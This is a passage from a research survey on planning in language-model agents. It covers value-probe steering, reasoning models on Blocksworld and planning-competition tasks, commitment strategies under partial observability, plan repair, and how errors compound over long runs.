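Δ*h* ≈ *B*Δ*v*.

To make an agent favour right over down, the researchers chose a Δ*v* that shortened the distance for right and lengthened it for down. They multiplied Δ*v* by *B* and by a strength factor, then added the result to the hidden state. In WebShop, each pair was two products on the same page, and the edit pushed their hidden states in opposite directions.

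This method, Natural Value Transport, shifted preferences towards the better action more consistently than the first one, mainly in later layers. Random edits of the same size did not have a consistent effect. In complete runs, with the probe picking the action to favour, the results were:

| Environment and model | Unsteered | Steered | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid success, Qwen2.5-7B | 14% | 30% | 24.2% |
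| Grid success, GPT-OSS-20B | 58% | 64% | 16.9% |
| Grid success, Qwen2.5-32B | 59% | 68% | 37.3% |
| WebShop reward, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.473 | 0.501 | 42.3% |
| WebShop reward, GPT-OSS-20B | 0.417 | 0.458 | 16.5% |
| WebShop reward, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.358 | 0.452 | 55.1% |

All six results improved, but the grid test used only 100 maps, and GPT-OSS-20B's gain of six maps could be chance. The probe identified the best move in 97.9% of Qwen2.5-7B's positions, so an agent that followed it would probably solve most maps, but the steered agent solved only 30%. Luo and colleagues wanted to test whether the information could influence the model's own choice, so they did not let the probe choose the moves.

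Some of the gain from steering in the grid may be unrelated to value. The grid prompts printed in the paper contain no record of past moves, so an agent that always takes its top choice can step back and forth between two explored cells until it runs out of steps. Unsteered, Qwen2.5-7B did this at some point in 85% of test runs, and steering reduced this to 64%. Any edit that changes a choice can break such a loop. Complete runs with random edits would show how much of the gain comes from breaking loops, but the paper reports random edits only for their effect on preferences.

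Luo and colleagues also replaced moves into known obstacles or off the grid with the best-scoring valid move, and they don't say whether they did the same in the unsteered runs. In WebShop, the probe misranked nearly one pair in five, and they suggest that these mistakes offset some of the gains over a long run. Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-OSS-20B also took invalid actions slightly more often there.

### Choosing after written reasoning

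Luo and colleagues asked the models for one action at a time. The grid prompt told the models not to explain, GPT-OSS-20B ran at low reasoning effort, and the probes used hidden states from before the models wrote anything. The largest model has 32 billion parameters. A small model that leaves information unused in a quick answer might still use it to choose an action if it reasons first.

There is some evidence that language model agents represent better actions than the ones they choose. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B in a larger grid with a key and a locked door. They estimated how much less valuable the model's action was than the best action from the position where the model appeared to place itself. The average loss was 0.47 when the model had to act at once and 0.27 after it had reasoned. The 0.47 figure is uncertain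 because the values behind it predicted only 29.2% of the model's held-out actions, while guessing among four directions would predict 25%.

The written reasoning strongly affected the model's choice. When Okcu and colleagues gave the model reasoning copied from a different decision, it put a probability of 60% to 67% on the action that went with the copied reasoning, and 13% to 17% on the one it had originally chosen. Editing its hidden states to steer it towards a particular action worked in only 3.6% of cases, no better than a random edit. In three cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its chosen direction and still went that way.

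Written reasoning doesn't always lead a model to choose the better action either. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) had Gemma2-27B, a 2024 model, choose among buttons with unknown average rewards. They told it to score each button by adding a bonus for rarely tried buttons to the average reward so far, then press the button with the highest score. Its written calculation identified the right button 87% of the time. When it did, the model still pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried (58%) more often than the one it had just identified (21%). Similarly, in the board-game finding, models write lookahead and then don't follow it. Reinforcement learning improved the choices of the two smaller Gemma2 models, so training can make an agent act on more of what it works out.

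A planner could help an agent that has no foresight, like the models that failed the path-star problem, or one that has foresight but doesn't use it. The gains that Wang and colleagues report for FLARE therefore don't show which problem the greedy agents had.

Probes also do not show how much the agent would have gained by using the information it ignored. *STOCKTAKE* (2026) argues that measuring this requires comparing the agent with a reference policy that has exactly the same information. On the grid, a planner that knew only the cells the agent had seen could play the same maps, and the difference in success would show how much the agent lost by using that information badly.

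## Reasoning models on classical planning problems

A classical planning problem states every relevant fact and gives each action a fixed effect, so the solver only has to work out what to do, as Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues note in *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024). Language models and planning programs are easy to compare on these problems because both can start from the same information. Researchers first used such problems to argue that language models cannot plan. More recently, the best models have matched specialised planners on them.

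### A problem with three blocks

Blocksworld has lettered blocks on a table and a hand that can hold one block at a time. Suppose that C is on A, and B stands on the table beside them. The goal is to have A on B and B on C. There are four actions:

| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| pick up *x* | *x* is on the table with nothing on it; the hand is empty | the hand holds *x* |
| put down *x* | the hand holds *x* | *x* is on the table; the hand is empty |
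| unstack *x* from *y* | *x* is on *y* with nothing on it; the hand is empty | the hand holds *x*; nothing is on *y* |
| stack *x* on *y* | the hand holds *x*; nothing is on *y* | *x* is on *y*; the hand is empty |

The shortest plan has six actions: unstack C from A, put down C, pick up B, stack B on C, pick up A, and stack A on B.

A program can check this plan by keeping a list of true facts. Before each action, it checks the action's preconditions against the list, and afterwards it updates the list. A plan is executable if the preconditions hold every time, and valid if the goal facts are also true at the end. Most of the studies below use a checker called VAL, which reads problems written in PDDL, a standard language for describing planning tasks.

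Stacking B on C first is a mistake, although it is legal and achieves one of the two goal facts after only two actions, when the correct plan has achieved neither. It leaves A at the bottom of the pile, and A needs to be at the top, so B has to come off again. The remaining distance *L* rises from 6 to 7 when the hand picks up B, and to 8 when it stacks B on C. A greedy policy that counted goal facts would make this mistake, which planning researchers know as the Sussman anomaly.

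The error is recoverable, like every error in Blocksworld, because putting down reverses picking up and unstacking reverses stacking. Other planning domains have dead ends. *LeanPlan* (Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues, 2026) describes one called Spanner, in which a worker walks one way along a path towards a gate with loose nuts and can use each spanner found on the way only once. If the worker walks past too many spanners without picking them up, *L* becomes infinite.

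### The claim that language models cannot plan

Subbarao Kambhampati, Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues at Arizona State University introduced a set of planning tests called PlanBench in 2022. The part they use most has 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, which take 2 to 16 actions to solve. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), an early paper from the group, found that GPT-3, Instruct-GPT3 and BLOOM all did badly at producing plans. In a user study from the same group, 11 of 50 participants also failed to write a valid plan.

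The group argued that language models retrieve text that roughly fits the question, and that retrieval is not enough for planning. Their best evidence came from Mystery Blocksworld, which has the same problems but replaces the names of the actions and facts with unrelated words. This makes no difference to a planning program. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, reported these success rates without a solved example in the prompt:

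| Model | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 35.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o | 35.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.6% | 0.8% |
| o1-preview | 97.8% | 52.8% |

When the prompt explained how to translate the disguised words back, GPT-4 still solved only 10% of the disguised problems. If it could do this simple translation and then solve the problems as well as it solved the ordinary ones, it should have done much better.

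The last row is from September 2024, a week after OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to write a long private chain of reasoning before it answers. The model did far better than the others, but its success rate fell to 23.6% on 110 larger problems that needed at least 20 actions. On 100 problems with impossible goals, it recognised 27 as impossible and wrote a full plan for 54. Fast Downward, a standard planning program, solved all 600 ordinary problems in about a quarter of a second each. The paper therefore supported the claim for ordinary language models and left it open for reasoning models.

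### Planning-competition tasks

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) compares language models with planning programs on a much harder test. It uses 360 newly generated tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The largest Blocksworld tasks have 477 blocks and plans of more than 1,000 actions. Each language model had one attempt per task, without tools, and the plan validator VAL checked the result. The planning programs had 30 minutes per task. They included LAMA, a common baseline, and Scorpion Maidu, which won the competition's track for finding any valid plan.

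In a second version of every task, random strings replaced all the names. The numbers of tasks solved, including results for models that the researchers added in 2026, were:

| Planner or model | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
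| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |

Every model that solved any tasks still solved fewer with random names, but Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 14 tasks. Recognising domains and relying on solutions seen in training does not explain this small loss. The model's reasoning showed that it often recognised four of the domains by their structure, including Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, but it lost seven tasks in those four domains and seven in the four it never recognised.

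In some domains, a simple rule is enough to produce a valid plan. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the goal towers from the bottom up. This rule solves the three-block problem and avoids the trap without comparing possible futures. *Planning with Transformers* (Futuhi and Sturtevant, 2026) trained small networks from scratch to carry out the same rule one instruction at a time, with an external memory. The networks solved over 99% of their Blocksworld problems. A high Blocksworld score is therefore weak evidence of lookahead, since it could come from a greedy policy with good step scores.

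Spanner also has a safe rule, which is to pick up every spanner before walking on. GPT-5 and both Gemini 3 models solved all 45 Spanner tasks, although the domain has dead ends. Sokoban has no comparable rule, and a box pushed into a corner can never come out. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 Sokoban tasks, while Scorpion Maidu solved 22. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also behind Scorpion Maidu in Miconic, a domain about running a lift, where plans can be very long but nothing is irreversible, so dead ends are not the only source of difficulty.

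Even so, a model has to find such a rule before it can follow it. If it reads the description of an unfamiliar domain with meaningless names and works out a way of acting that doesn't get stuck, it has probably reasoned about the consequences of actions, though perhaps once for the whole domain instead of once for each move.

### Long plans and wasted moves

Other 2026 results also favour reasoning models on large problems. *SafeGen-LLM* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 solved all 48 problems in a hard Blocksworld set, while Fast Downward solved 13 within five minutes each. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro could solve Blocksworld problems with over 100 goal blocks, while LAMA began to fail at about 25. However, LAMA had only a minute per problem, and each goal block was in a separate tower, so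 the model could uncover them one at a time.

In Bohnet and colleagues' results, Gemini solved about 58% of these problems but only 21% with a shortest plan, which doesn't fit their statement that its plans were as short as possible whenever it succeeded. When two goal blocks shared a tower, the success rate stayed the same, but the share solved with a shortest plan fell to 10%, and valid plans were typically 25% to 35% longer than necessary. Gemini seems to have had more trouble finding an efficient order when work on one goal interfered with another.

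Cheng and Ling (2026), in *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles*, tested newer models in October 2026. The models saw a four-by-four sliding puzzle and had to write the whole list of moves in one response, without tools. The main set had 320 boards with shortest solutions of 10 to 40 moves, and a harder set had 80 boards that needed 50 or 60. Each model tried every board three times:

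| Model | Solved, 10–40 moves | Solved with a shortest plan, 10–40 moves | Solved, 50–60 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | 100% | 26.7% | 100% |
| Fable 5 | 100% | 24.0% | 100% |
| Opus 5.5 | 100% | 10.1% | 100% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 84.2% | 0.0% | 67.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.5% | 0.0% | 64.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 60.0% | 0.0% | 10.0% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 56.0% | 0.8% | 11.7% |

The three strongest models never failed, but they wasted many moves on the longer puzzles. On the harder set, Astra averaged about 126 moves when 55 would have been enough.

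Cheng and Ling chose boards with a shortest solution in which every move brings a tile one step closer to its place. A model therefore never has to move a tile away from its goal, as many ordinary sliding puzzles require. The results show that models can keep track of a long sequence of moves, but they provide little evidence about how models handle traps like stacking B on C too soon.

Language models can also help find shortest plans by writing part of a search program. In Pereira and colleagues' system, GPT-5.6 Sol writes a formula for each domain that estimates *L*, together with a computer-checked proof that the estimate is never too high. In the lift domain, for example, the formula counts two actions for each waiting passenger, one for each passenger aboard and one for each other floor the lift must visit. If one passenger is waiting on another floor, this gives 2 + 0 + 2 = 4, which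 equals *L* because the shortest plan is to move, board, move and leave.

An ordinary search program then uses the formula to find a plan that is guaranteed to be shortest. It solved 281 of 900 competition tasks, compared with 221 for Scorpion, a leading planner of this kind. The model is not used while the program solves a task, so this is not evidence that the model can plan move by move. But it is hard to see how a model could write such formulas and prove them correct without reasoning about the consequences of actions.

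### Legal moves and reachable goals

In 90% of the weaker models' failures on the sliding-puzzle test, every move was legal but the plan did not end at the goal. *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (Huang, Cohn and Lipovetzky, 2025) reports a similar pattern in a language model that wrote whole plans. Adding chain of thought mainly made the plans more executable and did much less to make them valid. Reinforcement learning improved both, especially on longer problems. These results support a narrower version of the sceptical claim, that written reasoning helps a model check its next step more than it helps the model reach a distant goal.

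In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used 1,040 questions of eight kinds to test whether these are two separate abilities. Some concern a single transition, such as which actions are possible now or what an action changes. Others concern everything that could happen later. For example, one kind asks for a fact that can never become true, and another asks for a landmark, a fact that every valid plan must make true at some point. In the three-block problem, "nothing is on A" is a landmark.

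The researchers tested 11 open models from the Qwen, Gemma and Granite families, the largest with 27 billion parameters. Most of the models answered directly, with chain of thought, and with files in which they could record their search. The researchers then fitted statistical models from educational testing to the answers. The one they preferred gives each language model two abilities, θ₁ and θ₂, and each question two difficulties, *b*₁ and *b*₂:

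P(correct) = σ(θ₁ − *b*₁) × σ(θ₂ − *b*₂), with σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ).

Because the formula multiplies the two terms, strength in one ability cannot make up for weakness in the other. If the first difference is 2 and the second is −1, the chance of a correct answer is 0.88 × 0.27, or about 24%. Raising the first difference to 4 increases the chance only to 26%.

Huang and colleagues interpret the first ability as judging single transitions and the second as judging what is reachable. The first improved with model size and with chain of thought, while the second hardly changed. In a regression, the coefficient for the logarithm of model size was +4.34 for the first ability and +0.07 for the second. Chain of thought raised the first by 1.81 and lowered the second by 0.39.

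The evidence for two abilities rather than one is moderate. The preferred formula predicted 86.1% of held-out answers correctly, compared with 84.7% for a formula with a single ability. The interpretation of the second ability is also open to doubt. Questions that ask for every currently possible action require only the current state, but they were harder on the second scale than questions about landmarks or reachable facts.

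When Huang and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-27B a complete list of reachable facts, its accuracy on questions about reachable facts rose from 56.9% to 70.0%. When the model had to write a program to produce the list itself, accuracy fell to 35.4%. They conclude that the model can read such a list but cannot produce one. However, equivalent help made little difference to the other two kinds of reachability question, with accuracy going from 53.8% to 52.3% on landmarks and from 6.9% to 10.0% on naming an action that can never become possible. Most of those errors must have had a cause other than the missing list.

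These results may not apply to frontier models, which the study did not include. If they do apply, they matter for agents, because recognising an irreversible error means judging whether the goal is still reachable.

### Writing a plan and carrying it out

The competition results are strong evidence that language models can plan by reasoning. Wang and colleagues compare step-by-step reasoning to a greedy policy, but they tested models from 2024, when PlanBench scores were still low. Later reasoning models write valid plans of hundreds of actions in a single response, without a search program. To do this, they must either look ahead or score each step very accurately, and in both cases the early actions fit the later ones.

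Writing a plan is still an easier test than acting. If a model stacks B on C in its reasoning and then notices the problem, it can start again, and only the final answer counts. An agent that has actually stacked B on C needs two more actions to take it off and put it down, and an agent that has walked past a spanner cannot go back. Agents also often have to act with incomplete knowledge, whereas these tests provide every fact.

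*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) compares models writing a complete plan with models acting step by step through tools. Four models, including the small and fairly old Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, were given 50 tasks, ten of them unsolvable. When a model acted step by step, any action whose preconditions did not hold ended the run. The best combination of model and prompting method solved 78% of the solvable tasks by writing a plan, but no agent solved more than 40% by acting.

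Acting was not inherently harder than submitting a plan in this experiment, because an agent could look up the full task description, write a complete plan and then carry it out. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues prove that, given enough steps, this would do at least as well as submitting the plan. The agents mostly acted without checking the current state, and most failed runs ended with an illegal action. In both conditions, the models recognised fewer than 10% of the unsolvable tasks.

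Newer models may have a similar gap. *MindTopo* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on visual puzzles about mazes, knots and enclosures. All 13 scored lower when they had to act step by step than when they answered questions. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored 49.8% when acting and 59.5% when answering questions. But the interactive puzzles and the questions were different tasks, so the puzzles may have been harder.

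## How long a plan to commit to before looking again

An agent that can write a complete plan must still decide on its commitment, which is how much of the plan to carry out before it looks at the results and reconsiders. In the egg task, an agent could write all six actions at the start, assuming that there are eggs on countertop 2. This takes only one model call if the eggs are there, but the rest of the plan is useless if they aren't. An agent that walks somewhere, looks and then decides makes fewer assumptions but needs more calls. If it reconsiders too often, it may also abandon a good plan halfway or repeat the same steps without making progress.

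Commitment is separate from lookahead: FLARE looks ahead and a greedy policy does not, but both execute only one action before choosing again.

### Bold and cautious agents

Kinny and Georgeff studied this question before language model agents existed, in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991). They used a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid where an agent scores points by filling holes while objects appear and disappear. They varied how fast the world changed, how long planning took and how many steps of a plan the agent executed before reconsidering, from one step (a "cautious" agent) to the whole plan (a "bold" agent).

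Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious agents spent time rethinking plans that were still good. When the world changed quickly and planning took little time, cautious agents did better, because they noticed sooner that a hole had disappeared or a better one had appeared.

Three years later, Pollack tested 14 levels of commitment at 11 rates of change in a richer Tileworld, in *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*. The most committed agent beat the least committed one at every rate, though not significantly at the slowest and fastest. Its advantage first grew as the world changed faster, because time spent thinking did more harm, and then shrank, because ignoring new opportunities did more harm too. Pollack's strategy let a committed agent interrupt its plan if a new option was important enough, which may be why commitment never became a disadvantage.

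In Tileworld, time passes while the agent thinks. In most tests of language model agents, the world doesn't change while the agent thinks, so looking again uses more model calls but doesn't make the agent miss opportunities. The agent also has a different main reason to look, which is that it has not yet seen most of the world.

### Conservative and aggressive commitment

*Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of handling missing facts. A conservative agent relies only on facts it has observed or that the task description states, so it usually plans as far as a nearby subgoal, such as an unexplored room. An aggressive agent fills in every missing fact with an assumption, plans all the way to the goal and replans only when the environment rejects an action. Each agent either writes its own actions or describes the problem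 in PDDL for a standard planning program to solve.

One of the two environments was Coin Collector, with 100 problems of nine rooms each. The agent knows which room it is in and which room holds the coin, but not how the rooms connect. Common sense can't predict how numbered rooms connect, so the researchers gave some of the aggressive agents ten priors, which are statistics about the maps. For example, room 2 is directly east of room 1 in 86% of cases. Conservative agents never received the priors.

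This map is invented, but its two percentages come from the researchers' list. The agent is in room 4 and the coin is in room 2. The agent can see that room 9 is to the west. According to the priors, room 1 is north of room 9 84% of the time, and room 2 is east of room 1 86% of the time. Suppose both are true here, and room 9 also has a door to room 5.

| Call | Conservative agent | Aggressive agent |
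|---|---|---|
| 1 | go west to room 9; see rooms 1 and 5 | go west, north and east; take the coin |
| 2 | go north to room 1; see room 2 | |
| 3 | go east to room 2; take the coin | |

The conservative agent would need a fourth call if it tried room 5 first. If the two priors are independent, the aggressive agent's plan works 72% of the time.

Now suppose room 2 is north of room 1 instead. The aggressive agent goes west and north, and then the environment rejects its move east. From room 1 it can see room 2, so its second plan succeeds. It uses two calls and has one failed attempt, while the conservative agent still needs three calls and has no failures.

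Wrong assumptions do not always show up immediately. The simulator moves the agent in the planned direction even if the plan names the wrong room. In 20% of the aggressive agents' planning rounds, a move led to a different room from the one in the plan. Nearly all of these rounds later ended in a rejected action. In an environment that rejected fewer actions, the agent might have taken longer to notice the mistake.

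### Results on Coin Collector

These are the results for agents that wrote their own actions, with failed attempts and calls averaged per problem:

| Model and commitment | Solved | Failed attempts | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Flash, conservative | 100% | 0.03 | 4.23 |
| DeepSeek-Flash, aggressive | 99% | 3.10 | 4.09 |
| DeepSeek-Flash, aggressive with priors | 100% | 1.47 | 2.47 |
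| Gemini-3-Flash, conservative | 100% | 0.09 | 4.43 |
| Gemini-3-Flash, aggressive | 99% | 2.69 | 3.68 |
| Gemini-3-Flash, aggressive with priors | 100% | 1.51 | 2.51 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, conservative | 100% | 0.00 | 4.45 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, aggressive | 100% | 2.61 | 3.61 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, aggressive with priors | 100% | 1.62 | 2.62 |

With priors, the aggressive agents used about 40% fewer calls than the conservative ones. Without priors, they used only 3% to 19% fewer calls and failed about three times per problem.

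An aggressive agent makes one call per attempt, so a successful run takes one more call than the number of failed attempts. The number of calls a conservative agent makes depends mostly on the distance to the coin, rising from 3.14 when the coin is two moves away to 6.62 when it is five or six moves away. Aggressive commitment therefore saves the most calls when the coin is far away and few attempts fail.

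The 40% figure combines the effect of commitment with the effect of information, since only the aggressive agents had the priors. A conservative agent could use the same priors to decide which room to explore first, and would probably save some calls too. Huang and colleagues count this use of priors as a form of commitment and leave it to future work.

The agents that wrote PDDL showed a similar trade-off, but also had other problems. With DeepSeek-Flash, the conservative version, which avoided assumptions about unseen rooms, failed 1.59 times per problem, almost always because the model left the agent's old location in the file after the agent had moved. With Qwen3.8-27B, accuracy was only 73% to 76% at every level of commitment, largely because of errors in the PDDL itself.

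### Results on a modified ALFWorld

The other environment was a version of ALFWorld with five rooms, 15 receptacles and 15 objects. The agent had to find an object and move it to a receptacle in another room. There were no priors, but the rooms had realistic contents, so a model could guess where to look. The results for 100 problems were:

| Model and method | Solved | Failed attempts | Model calls |
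|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Flash, own plan, conservative | 100% | 1.33 | 5.69 |
| DeepSeek-Flash, own plan, aggressive | 98% | 2.83 | 3.81 |
| DeepSeek-Flash, PDDL, conservative | 63% | 11.58 | 24.41 |
| DeepSeek-Flash, PDDL, aggressive | 75% | 10.65 | 12.34 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, own plan, conservative | 100% | 0.14 | 5.89 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, own plan, aggressive | 100% | 2.67 | 3.67 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, PDDL, conservative | 30% | 5.29 | 18.26 |
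| Qwen3.8-27B, PDDL, aggressive | 26% | 3.07 | 6.20 |

For agents that wrote their own plans, aggressive commitment again cut calls by at least a third but caused more failures. With PDDL, conservative agents failed more often than aggressive ones and used two to three times as many calls, because they had to keep rewriting a formal model that was often wrong. Gemini-3-Flash attempted only ten problems, too few to compare the methods.

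### Treating priors as facts

Huang and colleagues conclude that the models treat priors almost as facts. When aggressive agents wrote PDDL files, they relied much more on connections with high prior probabilities than on those with low ones. This is not necessarily a mistake, because the file either lists a connection or leaves it out, and cannot express a probability such as 86%. An agent that must commit to a single map should include the likely connections.

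Better evidence comes from Gemini-3-Flash, which sometimes put a likely connection back in the file after observing that it did not exist. The priors raised its rate of failures that contradicted known facts from 0.47 to 0.79 per problem. The other two models showed no such increase.

The researchers calculated the priors from the test problems, so the percentages were exactly right. The experiment doesn't measure the harm wrong priors would do. An agent that trusts a statistic over its own observation would be slow to notice that the statistic was wrong.

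### Hybrid strategies

Two hybrid strategies combine the aggressive and conservative approaches. In the free version, the model chooses whether to make assumptions. In the fixed version, the agent starts out aggressive and becomes conservative after a set number of failures. With priors, agents that wrote their own plans used the free version much like the aggressive strategy, averaging about 1.4 failures and 2.5 calls per problem. The fixed version averaged fewer failures, about 1.05, but more calls, between 2.7 and 3.0.

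The hybrids were less reliable with PDDL. Without priors, the fixed version with DeepSeek-Flash failed 3.68 times per problem, more than either pure strategy, because the model often recorded the wrong starting room.

### Full-horizon and single-step planning

*Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues at Megagon Labs, 2026) compares similar extremes in tasks that involve looking up data. Its full-horizon planner writes every tool call in advance, runs them in order and replans only when one fails. Its single-step planner chooses one call, reads the result and then chooses the next.

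For example, one question is whether Google or Instagram's parent company has more employees. A full-horizon planner can decide in advance to look up Google, find Instagram's parent company, look that up and compare the two. It can write this plan without knowing the parent company's name, because a later call can refer to the result of an earlier one.

Four of the datasets ask questions about knowledge graphs. The fifth, based on HotpotQA, requires searching Wikipedia, often for several questions at once. The figures below are averages over GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B and Gemini-3-Flash:

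| Dataset | Accuracy, full-horizon | Accuracy, single-step | Input tokens, full-horizon | Input tokens, single-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KQA Pro | 86.2% | 85.9% | 25,000 | 90,000 |
| GrailQA | 77.4% | 73.5% | 14,000 | 33,000 |
| WebQSP | 77.9% | 76.8% | 6,000 | 21,000 |
| GraphQ | 65.2% | 60.3% | 18,000 | 36,000 |
| HotpotQA | 56.0% | 58.3% | 26,000 | 44,000 |

Full-horizon and step-by-step planning scored within four percentage points of each other in 17 of the 20 pairings of model and dataset. Gemini-3-Flash did better with full-horizon planning on GrailQA (by 15.4 points) and GraphQ (17.2 points), while Qwen3-235B did 9.8 points better with step-by-step planning on HotpotQA. Full-horizon planning used fewer input tokens in every case, mainly because a step-by-step planner rereads the tool descriptions at each call, but it saved output tokens only with GPT-5-mini.

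Both methods were less accurate on longer or more branching tasks, and in most cases neither gained an advantage. When the researchers made the tools less forgiving, for instance by returning only the top search result, both methods usually lost a similar amount of accuracy, although Gemini-3-Flash lost more when it planned step by step.

Planning everything first did little harm here because the question largely determined the steps, the data did not change, and a failed lookup could be tried again. Failed calls were also easy to detect because they returned no valid result. If a tool returned a plausible but wrong answer, the full-horizon agent would continue with its plan, though a single-step agent might miss the error too. Otani and colleagues note that single-step planning may be better for exploratory tasks or very uncertain environments, where an agent cannot choose its later steps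 until it sees the earlier results.

### Reconsidering too often

Gemini-3-Flash did poorly in single-step runs, where it also often repeated calls. On GrailQA, it made the same call with the same arguments at least twice in 29.3% of single-step runs, compared with 1.9% of full-horizon runs. In one HotpotQA run, a search for a film director's occupations failed, and the single-step agent sent the identical search again. After a similar failure, the full-horizon agent, which had to rewrite the rest of its plan, moved to another part of the question and reworded its search.

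Repetition does not always lower accuracy. On HotpotQA, GPT-5-mini repeated calls in 39.5% of its single-step runs and 6.3% of its full-horizon runs, but accuracy differed by only 1.2 points between the two settings.

An agent can also look at every result without making a new plan each time. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Plan*, tested this with Llama-3.3-70B, a 2024 model, in Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft. The agent saw the result of each action but wrote a new plan only at fixed intervals:

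| New plan | Reward | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.343 | 560 |
| Every four steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| Every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |

Planning every four steps worked best, though the differences were modest. In a graph-search game where the agent could see only nearby nodes, it backtracked most when it replanned at every step. The best interval depends on the model and the task. In the graph game, Gemini 2.5 Flash did better with no plan or a single initial plan than with frequent replanning.

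Models told to plan only when necessary tended to plan either always or never. Training worked better. After training on example runs and then with reinforcement learning, the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B decided for itself when to replan and reached a reward of 0.387 with 1,714 tokens.

### Keeping most of a broken plan

When a plan fails, an agent can either repair the broken part or start again. *Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared these options on 500 travel itineraries after a cancellation or closure. In the best full-replanning system, Gemini 3.8 Flash extracted the traveller's requirements and a constraint solver built a new itinerary. This system handled 97.0% of cases correctly, but its successful revisions changed 6.6 items on average and kept only 65% of the original bookings and activities. A repair program that used no language model handled 96.8%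 correctly, changed one item and kept 93%. The replanning system had no instruction to stay close to the old itinerary, so some of its changes were probably unnecessary.

*When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (Tewari, 2026) proposes putting a price on each change, since other people may be relying on the plan. If each changed item costs $30 in fees and inconvenience, replanning costs about $168 more than repair in the travel example. The new itinerary would have to be worth at least that much more than the repaired one, not counting the cost of computing it.

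The model also shows why long chains of dependent steps are fragile. If each step of a ten-step plan depends on the one before and a random step fails, the agent must recheck that step and every later one, which is 5.5 steps on average. If the plan is instead two independent chains of five steps, the average is three.

### Length and reversibility

In Coin Collector, a rejected move leaves the agent where it was and costs one attempt. The results show how cheap a failure has to be for aggressive commitment to pay. Let *c* be the cost of a model call and *f* the cost of a failed attempt. With DeepSeek-Flash, the average cost per problem is

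- conservative: 4.23*c* + 0.03*f*
- aggressive with priors: 2.47*c* + 1.47*f*.

The two are equal when *f* is about 1.2*c*, and the break-even points for the other two models are 1.1*c* and 1.4*c*. Without priors, the break-even point is at most about a third of *c*. Even with accurate priors, then, aggressive commitment is worthwhile in this game only if a failure costs at most slightly more than a model call. A wrong payment could cost thousands of times as much as a model call, and a payment system might accept it, in which case the agent would get no signal to replan.

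Huang and colleagues recommend aggressive commitment when the agent has reliable prior knowledge and failures do little harm, as when it can undo a wrong click on a familiar website. They recommend conservative commitment for tasks such as running a laboratory protocol. They have not tested either recommendation outside their two text environments. Their fixed hybrid would be a poor choice for the laboratory because it becomes cautious only after something has gone wrong.

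A short plan can do more damage than a long one. If an agent commits to 20 database lookups and the plan is wrong, it may lose only time. Sending money to the wrong account takes a single step, so it can happen even if the agent reconsiders after every action. An agent paying an invoice could therefore plan all its lookups at once, but stop before the payment to check the account number and the amount.

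## How errors compound over long runs

Even an agent that rarely makes mistakes can fail on a long run, because each step adds a small risk. How fast the risk of failure grows depends largely on whether the agent can recover from its mistakes.

### Errors with and without recovery

Suppose an agent makes an error on 1% of its steps and can never recover from one. Its chance of completing 100 steps without an error is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. For 1,000 steps, the chance is about 0.004%.

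Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this calculation around. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, its chance of success falls to *s* after

*H* = ln *s* / ln *p* steps.

With *s* = 0.5, an agent that is 99% accurate per step can run for 69 steps, and one that is 99.9% accurate can run for 693. An improvement of only 0.9 percentage points per step therefore lets the agent run for about ten times as many steps.

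Now suppose the agent can recover. After an error it is off track, and on each later step it has a 30% chance of getting back. If *x*ₜ is the share of runs on track after *t* steps, then

*x*ₜ₊₁ = 0.99*x*ₜ + 0.30(1 − *x*ₜ).

The share settles at 0.30/0.31, or about 97%, where losses equal gains. It reaches that level within about ten steps and stays there however long the run is.

Finally, suppose one error in ten is irreversible. Let *y*ₜ be the share of runs that are off track but can still recover:

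- *x*ₜ₊₁ = 0.99*x*ₜ + 0.30*y*ₜ
- *y*ₜ₊₁ = 0.009*x*ₜ + 0.70*y*ₜ

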